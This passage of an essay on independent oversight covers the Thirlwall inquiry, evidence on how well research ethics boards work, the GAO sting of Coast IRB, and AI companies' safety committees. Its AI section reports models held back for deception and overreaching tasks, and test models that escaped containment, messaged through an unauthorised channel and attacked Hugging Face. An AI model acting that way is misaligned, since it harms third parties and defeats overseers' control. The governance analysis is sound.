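The hospital could have asked Hawdon to record her first opinion of each death, then told her about the suspicion and asked her to look again. Withholding the suspicion at first could have limited bias, because a doctor who expects to find a murderer may read guilt into ambiguous notes. Telling her afterwards would have been right whether or not the suspicion was correct, since a reviewer who knows of an accusation can also find evidence against it.

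### What the inquiry concluded

Pilling, Barlow and Payne (2026) report in *‘Complete failure’ to protect babies from killer nurse Lucy Letby, inquiry finds* that Thirlwall found "a complete failure" to protect the babies and "a gulf between hospital leadership and clinicians". She concluded that earlier action would have saved some babies, but said nobody would ever know how many. She also described "an exercise in spin" to steer away from calling the police.

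Thirlwall criticised the outsiders too. In her view, the Royal College of Paediatrics and Child Health should have known as soon as the hospital engaged it that the matter belonged with the police, and should have told the hospital that a review was the wrong response. Instead, it accepted the invitation to review the service. The college's closing submission to the inquiry (2025) has a section on where its review went wrong. She also criticised the Care Quality Commission (CQC), which regulates health care in England, for failing to consider the data and ask the right questions. So a lack of information doesn't explain every outside failure.

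The Thirlwall Inquiry's *Transcript of Legal representatives of Core Participants Opening Statements 13 September 2024* (2024) records the former managers' lawyers urging the inquiry not to be "blinkered" by hindsight. Their concern is reasonable, because deaths can rise due to staffing, sicker patients or chance, and a manager in 2016 had no verdict to go by. But Thirlwall's main criticism was that the hospital never began safeguarding procedures, the formal steps for protecting people at risk of harm. She found that it needed only a suspicion to begin them, so her criticism doesn't depend on what the managers could have known about Letby's guilt.

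The board's role is less settled. In *The strange omission in the Thirwall inquiry report* (2026), the health policy scholar Chris Ham notes that the inquiry criticised the chief executive, medical director and nursing director for acting to protect the hospital's reputation. He argues that it gave too little attention to the failure of corporate governance and the role of the board. This matters for committee design because a board is supposed to notice when executives give it a partial account. Replacing three executives would help little if the next board relied on its executives in the same way.

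Several of the 17 recommendations would reduce executives' control over information. The Thirlwall Inquiry's *Chapter 45* recommends that every hospital trust (a public body that runs one or more hospitals) have board-level monitoring of all deaths of babies and children by 31 March 2027. A named person should report to the board on data about newborn babies at least every six months, and immediately if the data require urgent action.

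Another recommendation calls for a one-page protocol on suspicions that a health professional has deliberately harmed a patient. Managers would have to act at once on any concern raised in good faith, whether or not they believed it. They could drop a concern only if it was obviously irrational or malicious, and would have to record that judgement. The protocol would probably produce more false alarms, which are serious for the staff under suspicion. Thirlwall evidently thinks managers' discretion is the greater danger. On the day the report came out, the government promised a full response to the recommendations.

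### A national investigator outside the hospital and the regulator

In 2014, the safety researchers Carl Macrae and Charles Vincent argued that health care needed a permanent national investigator, like the bodies that investigate air crashes. Hospitals mostly investigated their own incidents, and public inquiries came years later and disbanded once they had reported. A permanent body could build expertise and examine problems that recur in many hospitals. It would look for causes without assigning blame, and because it would be separate from regulators, it could examine whether regulation had contributed to the harm.

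England created such a body in 2017. It is now the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), and it investigates safety concerns in the National Health Service and private health care. The law gives it a "safe space", meaning it can generally keep what staff tell its investigators confidential. It makes recommendations but can't force hospitals to follow them. Its effect on patients is therefore hard to measure, because a good investigation may change nothing if hospitals ignore it.

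The government recently tried to abolish HSSIB as a separate body. Penny Dash's 2025 review of patient safety recommended moving HSSIB's functions to the CQC, to coordinate and simplify the many organisations responsible for safety, and ministers put the change in their Health Bill. There is a sensible argument for the move, since hospitals receive recommendations from many bodies, and a regulator that also investigates could use later inspections to check whether hospitals had acted on its findings.

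Opponents thought the move would create a conflict of interest between investigating and regulating. Patient Safety Learning's *Proposals to transfer the Health Services Safety Investigations Body functions* (2026) describes a discussion among patient safety managers who feared that staff would share less with an organisation that also inspects hospitals. The bill would have kept the legal safe space, but the managers doubted that staff would keep trusting it. Macrae and a group of members of Parliament raised similar concerns.

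The fear about staff is plausible but untested, since it rests on what people expect their colleagues to do. The Chester case gives more direct support to the argument about conflicts of interest. Thirlwall found that the CQC had failed to ask the right questions, and an investigator inside the CQC would have had to report that failure by their own employer.

The government dropped the plan in October 2026, while the bill was in the House of Lords. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Health Bill* (2026), a fact sheet updated on 22 October, confirms that HSSIB will keep its current legal status under the latest proposals. The decision settles where the investigators will work for now, but it isn't evidence of whether separate investigators prevent more harm.

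### The costs of bringing in outsiders

Outside reviews take time, and an institution can use them to put off a decision. At the Countess of Chester, one review led to another while the hospital delayed calling the police. Letby was off the ward by then, but ITV reported that executives had planned to return her to it until the doctors resisted. A committee that asks for an outside review should therefore decide at the same time what will stay on hold until the review is finished.

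Outsiders also cost more and are harder to find. *Barriers to attendance at a tertiary hospital's perinatal mortality meeting* notes that local reviews are cheaper and simpler to organise than national ones. The British Association of Perinatal Medicine's draft framework, *Neonatal Mortality Governance* (2025), proposes that regional networks keep lists of clinicians willing to review other hospitals' cases. For complex cases, such as those involving heart or brain surgery, the networks would have to look in other regions. Reviewers who regularly review cases for each other's hospitals might become reluctant to criticise, as colleagues on an IRB may be.

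Outside reviewers may also lack local knowledge. They may not learn from the notes that a ward's alarm had been faulty for weeks or that staff routinely ignored a written rule. A panel of insiders and outsiders avoids much of this problem, as long as the insiders had no part in the incident.

Recommendations from outside reviewers may not be carried out, because the reviewers usually leave once the report is finished and insiders may feel little responsibility for a plan they didn't write. Internal reviews have trouble with follow-through too. In the study of severe pregnancy complications, hospitals drew up an action plan for fewer than half of the cases, and only a fifth of those plans included a check on whether practice had changed.

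The national review tool hasn't solved the problem either. In its 2024 results, only 10 percent of planned actions counted as strong. Strong actions generally change equipment or the way work is organised, while weak ones, such as reminders and training sessions, rely on people's memory. The tool doesn't track whether hospitals carry out their plans, according to the *Birth Activists Briefing* from AIMS, a charity that campaigns on maternity care. The team behind the tool had to run a separate survey to collect examples of what hospitals had done.

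An AI company investigating a serious incident could avoid the worst of these problems by having its safety committee, rather than the executives responsible for the product, commission the outside review. The committee should write the review's question, give the reviewers every concern staff have raised, including those managers don't believe, and receive the full report directly. It should then assign each recommendation it accepts to a named executive, as it would any other problem it finds. These suggestions are inferred mostly from one hospital's failures, but they would cost a company very little.

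## Testing whether a committee's decisions are sound

Independence is worth having only if it helps a committee make better decisions. Anyone who sets up a committee also needs a way to check how good its decisions are, because outsiders can approve something dangerous without reading the file, and employees can get every decision right.

Medicine has no validated measure of how well an IRB protects people, and committees that review the same proposal often disagree about it. The most promising checks test decisions directly, for instance by submitting a deliberately flawed proposal to see whether the committee notices the flaws.

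### What regulators know about IRBs' effectiveness

Abbott and Grady's 2011 systematic review of research on US IRBs found no study that measured how well the boards protected research participants. In 2023, GAO found that the two agencies that oversee IRBs, the FDA and HHS's Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), hadn't assessed this either, because they hadn't settled on a way to do it. The agencies inspect boards for compliance with the regulations. *Aligning clinical research ethics with community-engaged and participatory research*, also from 2023, reports that there is little or no published data on the outcomes of boards' reviews.

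GAO recommended that the agencies bring experts together to examine possible measures and adopt suitable ones. The agencies held meetings, including a public webinar summarised in OHRP and FDA's *On Differing Approaches to Measuring and Ensuring IRB Effectiveness* (2024). GAO later closed the recommendation as implemented, although HHS adopted no new measure. The webinar's moderator, the NIH bioethicist Holly Taylor, said the field did not yet know how to judge IRBs' effectiveness, or how to compare commercial boards with those at academic medical centres.

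Nine of the 11 IRBs that GAO interviewed had data on their own performance, but most of it covered the volume of reviews, speed, customer satisfaction or compliance with rules. A board can be fast and well organised and still make bad decisions. Rosenfeld (2020), in *Institutional Review Board Assessment*, traces the emphasis on speed partly to competition between commercial boards, which he thinks improved the administration of IRBs generally.

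Counting the participants who come to harm instead would be unreliable. Luke Gelinas, who chairs IRB panels at Advarra, told the webinar that people can be harmed even in a study that a board reviewed well, because research carries risks that no board can remove. A careless board can also be lucky and see nobody harmed. Advarra would prefer not to be judged on harms, but his argument is sound. Rosenfeld adds that researchers would struggle to find a comparison group, since they can't expose people to risky studies that nobody has reviewed.

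### Giving the same proposal to two committees

Researchers can test whether committees agree even if nobody can say which decisions are right. Plous and Herzog (2001), in *Reliability of protocol reviews for animal research*, recruited a random sample of 50 US committees that review experiments on animals. Each committee submitted three proposals it had recently reviewed, and another committee in the study reviewed them again. The two committees' approval decisions were statistically unrelated. When one committee had turned a proposal down, the other usually approved it.

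Two committees can't both be good at telling sound proposals from unsound ones if their decisions on the same proposals are unrelated. The proposals may have been part of the problem, since reviewers judged 61 percent of them to be hard to understand, poorly designed or unconvincing about the type and number of animals. A committee has to guess what the researcher means when a proposal is unclear. The second review also presumably had no effect on the real experiments, so some members may have taken less care with it.

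These were animal committees, but IRBs disagree too. The sociologist Laura Stark told the OHRP and FDA webinar that audits had shown different IRBs reaching different decisions on the same study. She spent time with three boards and found that they relied heavily on their own past decisions in similar cases, which she calls local precedents. Two boards can therefore each be consistent and still disagree. This makes the disagreement look less like carelessness, but it doesn't help participants much, since the risk they face is the same whichever board's precedents were applied.

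Agreement doesn't prove good judgement either, because two committees can overlook the same problem. Rosenfeld suggests that boards check their own consistency by comparing each decision with earlier ones and explaining any difference. A safety committee at an AI company could do this from its second decision onwards, though it would have to avoid treating an early mistake as a precedent.

### How inconsistency hides the effect of independence

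Inconsistent decisions also make it hard to learn whether independence matters. The following numbers are invented to show why.

Suppose a committee of insiders and a committee of outsiders each judge the same 100 projects, and loyalty leads the insiders to approve ten they would otherwise have refused. If the committees were perfectly consistent in every other way, they would disagree about only those ten projects, and the outsiders would be stricter every time. Chance would produce such a lopsided result only about once in 500 tries, so the effect of loyalty would be obvious.

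Now suppose committees are inconsistent and disagree about 30 of the 100 projects. The outsiders are stricter on 20 of these and the insiders on ten. The outsiders still refuse ten more projects overall, so loyalty matters as much as before. But two equally strict committees would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in ten by chance. Researchers would need well over 200 projects to have an 80 percent chance of a statistically significant result. An AI company that made ten release decisions a year would take more than 20 years to reach that number, even if two committees judged every model.

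Real comparisons are usually even harder, because independent committees and others judge different projects. So a small study that finds no difference between them may have been unable to detect one. If committees are as inconsistent as Plous and Herzog's results suggest, making their decisions more consistent might prevent more mistakes than changing who sits on them.

### The fake device that Coast IRB approved

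In 2008, GAO investigators tested three independent boards by asking them to approve a study of a medical device that didn't exist (Kutz 2009, *Human Subjects Research*). They invented a company with a mailbox for an address, a researcher with a forged medical licence, and a gel called Adhesiabloc that was supposed to help women heal after surgery. The gel resembled several examples of high-risk devices in the FDA's guidance. The investigators wrote the study plan from information on the internet and left parts of it vague.

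The plan called for surgical staff to pour a litre of the gel into the patient's abdomen. It identified only 2.5 percent of the gel's contents and required the surgeon to be out of the room when an assistant applied it, according to the hearing transcript in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Institutional Review Boards That Oversee Experimental Human Testing for Profit* (2012). The investigators had based the plan on a real study of a product that the FDA withdrew after deaths and infections.

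Two boards, Argus in Arizona and Fox in Illinois, objected. One asked for the results of the animal tests mentioned in the plan. The other asked for the diagram that the researcher would use to record his incisions, and one of its members called the study the riskiest he had seen at that board. The investigators couldn't answer the boards' questions, so they withdrew the proposal from both.

The third board, Coast IRB in Colorado, approved the study by seven votes to none. It had asked only for minor edits, such as a consent form that someone with a fifth-grade education could read. The investigators had falsely told Coast that the FDA had already cleared the gel for sale. Coast didn't check this claim in the FDA's public database and never saw the animal tests, yet it recorded in its minutes that no risk assessment was needed.

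The transcript shows that the seven people who agreed had made far fewer than seven separate judgements. The doctor with primary responsibility for the study told the others that it looked fine and that the gel was probably very safe. One doctor asked whether the FDA had really cleared the gel, but nobody found out, and he said the answer wouldn't change his recommendation. The chair relied on that recommendation and voted without reading the full plan.

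Coast routinely voted within 48 hours of receiving a study, and it had sent the investigators a coupon for a free review. Its chief executive, Daniel Dueber, told Congress that board members were independent contractors who knew nothing about the company's finances. Four were doctors and one was a nurse. The board approved the study even though, if his description is accurate, it had medical expertise and some separation from the business.

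After Congress asked for documents about the study, Coast found within hours that the study was a sham, which it could have discovered five months earlier. Dueber promised reforms, but in April 2009 the FDA sent Coast a warning letter. FDA's *Questions and Answers on Coast IRB April 14, 2009 Warning Letter* (2009) explains that Coast agreed not to review new FDA-regulated studies or allow new participants into the roughly 300 studies it was overseeing. Important customers then withdrew their studies, according to The Scientist's *Troubled IRB closes shop* (2009), and Coast closed within weeks.

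### What a test of three boards can show

The test proves that a real board could unanimously approve a dangerous study, but it provides almost no evidence about how many boards would. The three boards weren't a random sample, because the investigators picked ones that seemed to require less paperwork. Even with a random sample, one approval out of three would be compatible with a true approval rate anywhere from about 1 to 91 percent. Dueber had an obvious motive for asking Congress why the investigators hadn't tested 40 or 50 boards, but the question was fair.

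The test also does not show that dependence on fees caused the mistake, because the two boards that objected were private boards in a similar position.

Coast called the test a fraud and said that FDA rules didn't require it to check a researcher's credentials or whether a company existed. That is a reasonable defence for missing the forged licence, which none of the three boards questioned, but a poor one for missing the lack of animal tests. Those tests were the main evidence of safety, and a board could notice their absence without suspecting a lie. One of the other boards asked for them.

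The FDA said it had no specific knowledge that any other study Coast had reviewed lacked adequate protection. One bad decision can't show whether Coast's other decisions were sound. If another board had reviewed a random sample of Coast's 300 active studies, the results would have given a much better idea of whether the fake gel was an exception.

### Why the approval rate misleads

At the hearing, Representative Edward Markey said Coast's records showed it had approved all 356 studies it had reviewed in five years, with one dissenting vote out of 2,492. Dueber disputed the figures, saying Coast had approved more studies and that Markey might be looking at numbers from its internal audits.

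Even if Markey was right, a very high approval rate is weak evidence against a board. Suppose two of every 100 projects are dangerous. A committee that refuses those two approves 98 percent of projects, but so does a committee that refuses two safe projects and approves the dangerous ones. A committee that approves everything without reading it will make the right decision on 98 of every 100 projects.

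The rate also leaves out much of what a good committee does. Rosenfeld points out that few studies today are plainly unethical, so a board often contributes most by making an acceptable study safer. If the researchers fix a serious flaw at the board's request, the study counts as an approval. If they drop the study after hearing the criticism, as GAO's investigators did, it may not count as a decision.

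A target for refusals would make things worse, because a committee could meet it by refusing minor projects. The near-total lack of dissent at Coast is more suspicious than its approval rate, since seven people judging hundreds of studies would normally disagree more often. But some boards talk until everyone agrees, in which case the vote wouldn't show that members had disagreed earlier.

### Five checks and their weaknesses

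A company can check its committee in several better ways, although people who want a good result can manipulate all of them.

| Check | What it can catch | How people can game it |
|---|---|---|
| Planted test cases | Failure to notice a serious flaw | Warn the committee, or plant only easy cases |
| Second review of a sample | Arbitrary decisions | Pick the sample, or tell the second panel what the first decided |
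| Log of dissent and changed decisions | Members who defer to one person, and questions nobody answered | Settle disputes before the meeting, or record token objections |
| Outcomes after approval | Risks the committee underestimated | Make vague predictions, or under-report incidents |
| Outside inspection | Broken rules and missing records | Tidy the files and follow the checklist |

Planted cases are the only check on this list in which somebody knows the right answer in advance. GAO included them, as "mock protocols", among the methods it suggested to HHS. For an AI company, inventing a whole model would be difficult, but it would be easy to remove a worrying test result from an old model's file, leaving the references to it elsewhere in the file. The test would be whether anyone on the committee asks for the missing result. Some of the planted cases should be safe, so that a committee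 can't pass by refusing everything. The committee should also agree to the practice when it is set up, or its members may feel as Coast did.

Passing a few such tests is weaker evidence than it seems, because a committee that catches ten out of ten planted flaws could still be missing about a quarter of similar flaws. Failing one test is more informative, especially if the flaw was obvious.

A second review suits decisions that have no known right answer. The second panel should get the same file as the first and decide without knowing what the first panel concluded. Dueber said that Coast had audited 50 to 60 studies in three years and overturned some of its original approvals. That was better than no second review, but Coast was checking itself, and the audits evidently didn't fix its habits. When two panels disagree, a company should find out why rather than assume that the second is right,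 because the cause may be a missing fact or an unclear standard that it can fix.

A log of dissent would probably have exposed Coast's problem earlier than any other check. It would have shown an unanswered question about FDA clearance and, over time, how rarely anyone departed from the primary reviewer's opinion. A useful log records what members thought before the discussion, how they voted, and which questions were still open at the vote. Rosenfeld notes that IRBs have kept minimal minutes because of worries about privacy and liability. He also suggests surveying members about whether they feel heard, which might reveal objections they were unwilling to put on the record.

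Outcomes are more useful if the committee has said beforehand what it expects. Gelinas suggested asking whether harmful events were more common than anyone might have expected, and whether the information the board had justified its decision. Before a release, members of an AI safety committee could each write down how likely they think particular incidents are in the next six months, and somebody could later compare these estimates with what happened. This proposal has not been tested. It can reveal risks that the committee underestimated, but not safe projects that it wrongly stopped, because refused projects produce no outcomes.

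US regulators rely on outside inspections but carry out few of them. OHRP aims for three or four routine inspections a year. It oversees 1,641 organisations with IRBs, so visiting them all would take about 400 years even at four a year. The FDA averaged 133 inspections a year between 2010 and 2021. It found in its own assessment that independent boards, which review about half of the research it regulates, made up less than 5 percent of the IRBs it had selected for inspection. According to GAO, the FDA now plans to inspect independent boards at least once every five years. HHS said in December 2025 that staff cuts were slowing OHRP's work on choosing which boards to inspect.

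Inspectors are also more likely to find a bad decision if they read more files. An FDA inspection covers up to three studies, while OHRP's teams look at 30 to 50 and watch one or two meetings. If one approval in 20 were badly wrong, three files picked at random would include a bad one about 14 percent of the time, and fifty would include at least one 92 percent of the time, though the inspectors would still have to recognise it. The FDA had inspected Coast several times before the undercover test without discovering that the full board would pass a study its chair hadn't read. It had even banned Coast from approving studies without a full board meeting, partly because the chief executive had involved himself in those approvals.

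Inspections that look only at documents are weaker still. *Flying Blind* (Shum, Hey and colleagues, 2024) searched the guidance materials of 35 institutions for words related to 15 aspects of a study's scientific merit. Only 53 percent mentioned reducing bias, and 10 percent mentioned controlling for confounders, which are outside factors that can distort a result. These gaps are worrying, but a board may discuss bias without a written instruction to do so, or ignore an instruction it has.

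Accreditation, in which a private body certifies that a board meets its standards, has a similar limitation. Some experts told GAO that the only active US accreditor concentrates on policies and paperwork and doesn't audit meetings or decisions. In the accreditor's own survey, 73 percent of respondents thought accreditation had strengthened the protection of participants. But they all worked for accredited organisations, which had paid for the certificate, and only 41 percent of those asked replied. An AI company would learn more from an outside inspector who watched the committee at work and reviewed a random sample of its decisions, including the raw test results behind them.

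## Safety committees in AI companies today

As of December 2026, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has the clearest power of any AI company's committee to stop a model's release. It can hold back a model even if the model passes the company's own risk thresholds, and OpenAI has promised California's attorney general that the committee will keep this power. At Anthropic, an outside trust can choose most of the directors, but the company's share prospectus doesn't make clear who decides whether to release a dangerous model. Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI have mostly left such decisions to executives and internal councils.

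OpenAI's safety committee has formally asked for a delay at least twice. The public doesn't know which models it delayed or why, so outsiders can't judge whether those decisions were sound.

### OpenAI's committee with and without the chief executive

OpenAI's board created a safety committee in May 2024. Four directors led it, including the chief executive, Sam Altman, and the other members were five senior employees (OpenAI, 2024). Six of the nine members therefore worked for the company. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board.

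Four months later, OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced a different committee, chaired by Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former Sony lawyer. Altman and the employees were no longer members, and the committee could now delay a release until the company dealt with its safety concerns. A spokesperson declined to comment on Altman's departure from the committee, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* (2025).

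The changes to OpenAI's safety committee are weak evidence of what happens when an executive leaves such a committee. OpenAI removed Altman and the staff from the committee and gave it the power to delay releases all at the same time, so the effects of these changes can't be separated. The first version of the committee also lasted only about four months, leaving almost no record to compare with the second.

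The change removed five technical experts from the committee, including the heads of security and alignment. The committee still hears from OpenAI's safety and security teams, whose members can explain the work but don't vote on it. The evidence from IRBs and trial steering committees supports roughly this arrangement.

### The agreement with California's attorney general

OpenAI started as a nonprofit. In October 2025 it turned its business into a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a public mission alongside its shareholders' interests. The nonprofit kept control of the business. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, agreed not to object in return for promises set out in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

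Under the memorandum, the safety committee belongs to the nonprofit. Its chair sits on the nonprofit's board but not the company's, although he can attend the company's board meetings and receives the same information as its directors. A contract gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. It can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models", even if the company's thresholds would permit the release.

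Kolter said the agreement largely confirmed powers the committee already had, according to O'Brien's *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (2025). It mainly made those powers harder to take away. A court can settle disputes over the memorandum, and OpenAI can't end it without the attorney general's consent. But the clause on halting releases also allows changes to the committee's authority, and the nonprofit only has to give the attorney general advance notice of material changes.

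The memorandum also bars directors from considering shareholders' financial interests when they decide on safety. This rule is hard to enforce because nobody can check what a director was thinking. A director who favors a release could also sincerely argue that it serves the mission because a less careful competitor would otherwise release first.

The scope of the approval right is also uncertain, because the contract that would settle it is not public. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, points out that OpenAI has not publicly explained which decisions count as "safety and security" issues.

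### Two committees at one company

OpenAI also has a Safety Advisory Group made up of its own staff. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on catastrophic risks, the group reviews a model's test results and safeguards and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then decides whether to release the model. The Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

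| Part of independence | Safety and Security Committee | Safety Advisory Group |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliation | Directors from outside the company's staff | Employees |
| Financial interests | Some directors have stakes in firms that do business with OpenAI | Employees often own shares in the company |
| Appointment and resources | The nonprofit's board controls it; it has no known staff of its own | Company leadership appoints its members for one-year terms |
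| Information | Briefings from executives and contact with safety teams | Detailed test reports, and the right to ask for more evaluation |
| Authority | Can halt a release | Can only advise |

The advisory group is weaker than a typical DSMB, because OpenAI's leaders can reject its advice and can also decide before it has given any. The framework lets them decide early so that the group can't "filibuster". The leaders also appoint the group's chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs. When OpenAI published the framework in April 2025, it didn't name the group's members.

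One rule lets employees ask for a summary of the group's recommendation on a model, except for highly sensitive information. This makes it harder for executives to release a model against the group's advice without any staff finding out.

### Overlapping boards and part-time members

The Safety and Security Committee has more independence than the advisory group, but most of the nonprofit's directors have divided loyalties. Nine of the 11 also sit on the company's board, according to the *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical review of OpenAI's first year under the memorandum. These nine owe duties to both bodies, and supervising the company on the nonprofit's behalf means, in practice, supervising themselves.

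Some directors also have business ties to OpenAI. The *OpenAI Report Card* says D'Angelo owns a personal stake in the chip company Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the memorandum. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers, according to Not For Private Gain. No evidence shows that these ties have affected a safety decision. But the board decides which of its directors count as independent, so it is judging its own members' conflicts of interest.

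Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI, is the second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board. He joined the board and the safety committee in September 2026, about six weeks before the memorandum's deadline for appointing such a director. If the committee's four earlier members have all stayed, two of its five members now have no seat on the company's board.

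Christiano seems an unlikely choice for a company that wants a compliant committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three. He also wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The *OpenAI Report Card* suggests his appointment was a public relations move. It might have been, but he can still vote against a release.

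The committee's lack of staff may be a bigger weakness than its membership. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit has anyone dedicated to helping them oversee the company. The memorandum requires the company to lend the nonprofit the people and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. The committee can therefore probably get help, but borrowed employees would still depend on the company for their careers, like a sponsor's own statistician who prepares reports for a DSMB.

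### Two delays and a cancelled release

In November 2025, Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever halted a release, saying its proceedings were confidential. Six months later, he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which Musk co-founded, that the committee had "formally requested a delay of models" twice (Lopatto and Field 2026, The Verge). Not For Private Gain reports that, according to Kolter, the committee had also often caused delays by asking for more data before its final review, and nobody had pushed back when it used its authority.

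This is better evidence than a written policy, since it shows that the committee does more than receive briefings. But OpenAI may have accepted the delays without resistance because it respects the committee, or because the committee asked only for delays that did the company little harm. To tell which, we would need to know how long the delays lasted and what the company gave up.

In the best-known decision to hold back a model, OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to go beyond what it was supposed to do when pursuing a task (Jackson, *Scrapping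 Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, 2026).

The public accounts don't credit the committee with a part in the decision. Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) and the CBS report attribute it to OpenAI, and Jackson calls it "seemingly unilateral". This can't be one of the two delays Kolter described, because he had testified months earlier. The committee may have pressed for the decision in private, or executives may have cancelled the release before the committee needed to act.

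A committee matters most when executives want to go ahead, and here they apparently didn't, so the case provides little evidence about whether the committee works. It does show that executives will sometimes stop a valuable product themselves. OpenAI made the announcement just before its annual developer event, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz.

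OpenAI had already slowed down an earlier model that summer. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the company added safety testing before releasing GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI also paused its largest planned training run of one kind while strengthening its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). The public record doesn't show whether the committee asked for either step.

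Legal authority may also be weaker in a crisis than it appears on paper. In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Altman. He returned four days later, after a revolt by employees and pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). An independent review found that a breakdown in trust, not a concern about safety, had prompted the firing. Even so, the episode would give any director reason to hesitate before making a decision that staff and investors strongly opposed.

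### An accident before any release

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed its most serious known failure. Models that it was still testing had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, about 1,200 copies of the models had exchanged messages through an unauthorised channel, although they were supposed to be isolated from each other. Around 700 of them joined the attack.

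OpenAI had warnings. On 27 June its responders linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". The models crashed an internal server on 4 July, and the company fixed it and resumed its cybersecurity tests three days later. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were behind the attack, and did so only after Hugging Face had made the attack public.

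An AI model can evidently do harm during testing, as a drug can during a trial. A committee that only approves releases would have had nothing to decide in this case, but OpenAI's committee also oversees development, so it could have set conditions for the tests. It is unknown whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings.

OpenAI says the committee is overseeing the investigation. That is better than leaving it to the managers who ran the tests. But the investigation should cover whether the committee's own oversight failed, and the committee's members are poorly placed to judge that.

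### The preparedness team and the dismissed employees

A committee of part-time directors relies on the company's safety staff for most of what it knows. Two disputes in 2026 concerned those staff.

In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause a catastrophe. OpenAI denied this. A spokesperson told The Next Web that the company had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and self-improving AI, all of whom reported to Jain. The two accounts disagree about whether a team still existed, but Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI preparedness team* that they agree on how OpenAI had divided the work among senior staff.

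It matters more to the committee whether anyone still considers all the risks together. Separate specialists may know more about their own subjects, but they could miss a danger that arises from a combination of an AI model's abilities. If Jain's office combines their findings, the committee may have lost nothing, but it would depend heavily on one executive's summary.

In October, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who worked on safety and alignment. The three then wrote to the Safety and Security Committee and the Safety Advisory Group. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (2026), they deny leaking information to the press about AI designs that would be harder to monitor. Korbak and Balesni say that they dealt with outside safety organisations as part of their jobs, and that the company was still writing its rules on such contacts during the Hugging Face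 investigation. Wang, who had access to an executive's email for recruiting, says she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

The letter gives OpenAI's side only as allegations and rumours that the three set out to answer. Its writers have an obvious grievance, and the letter can't show whether the dismissals were fair. Korbak and colleagues also say the firings have made people they worked with afraid to speak. That is plausible, but they had already left and couldn't observe the effect directly.

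They recommend that OpenAI keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors in the company, stop making models harder to monitor, and state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. These changes could affect what the committee learns, regardless of who was right about the dismissals. If staff don't know which conversations could get them fired, they may avoid useful ones as well as improper ones.

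### Anthropic's trust and who controls the board

Anthropic's main safeguard is its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is designed to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company. The trust can appoint and remove four of the company's seven directors. According to Stokel-Walker, Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, and its founders kept 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors.

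The trust's appointees can outvote the other three directors only if the trust fills all four of its seats. In October 2026 it had filled three and had left the fourth empty since May, so its appointees could only tie with the other directors, two of whom were founders who also ran the company. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), reports that the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest.

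The trustees are financially independent of the company, but less clearly independent in how they are appointed. They elect their own successors, but the founders helped choose the first trustees. One trustee, the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left in August 2026 to become an Anthropic executive (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Nothing suggests that he did the trust's work less well because of it. But a trustee who hopes for a job at the company has a reason not to oppose it, even without owning shares. The VIGOR chair's later consulting contract with Merck raised the same concern.

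Choosing directors is also a slow way to influence a release. A company might decide to launch a model within days, while the trust would have to persuade its directors to object, or else replace them. The law professor Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he hadn't seen an explicit requirement to defer to the board on such decisions. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's safety policy left these decisions to the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer", who had to inform the directors and the trust before going ahead. Under such a rule, the trust would know about a risky release but couldn't veto it.

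Public benefit status is no substitute for a committee with a specific power it can use before a release, as OpenAI's has. Experts told the Associated Press that Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure whether it benefits society (ABC News, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, 2026). The political scientist Sarah Kreps said the real test would come when the public benefit became costly.

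### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

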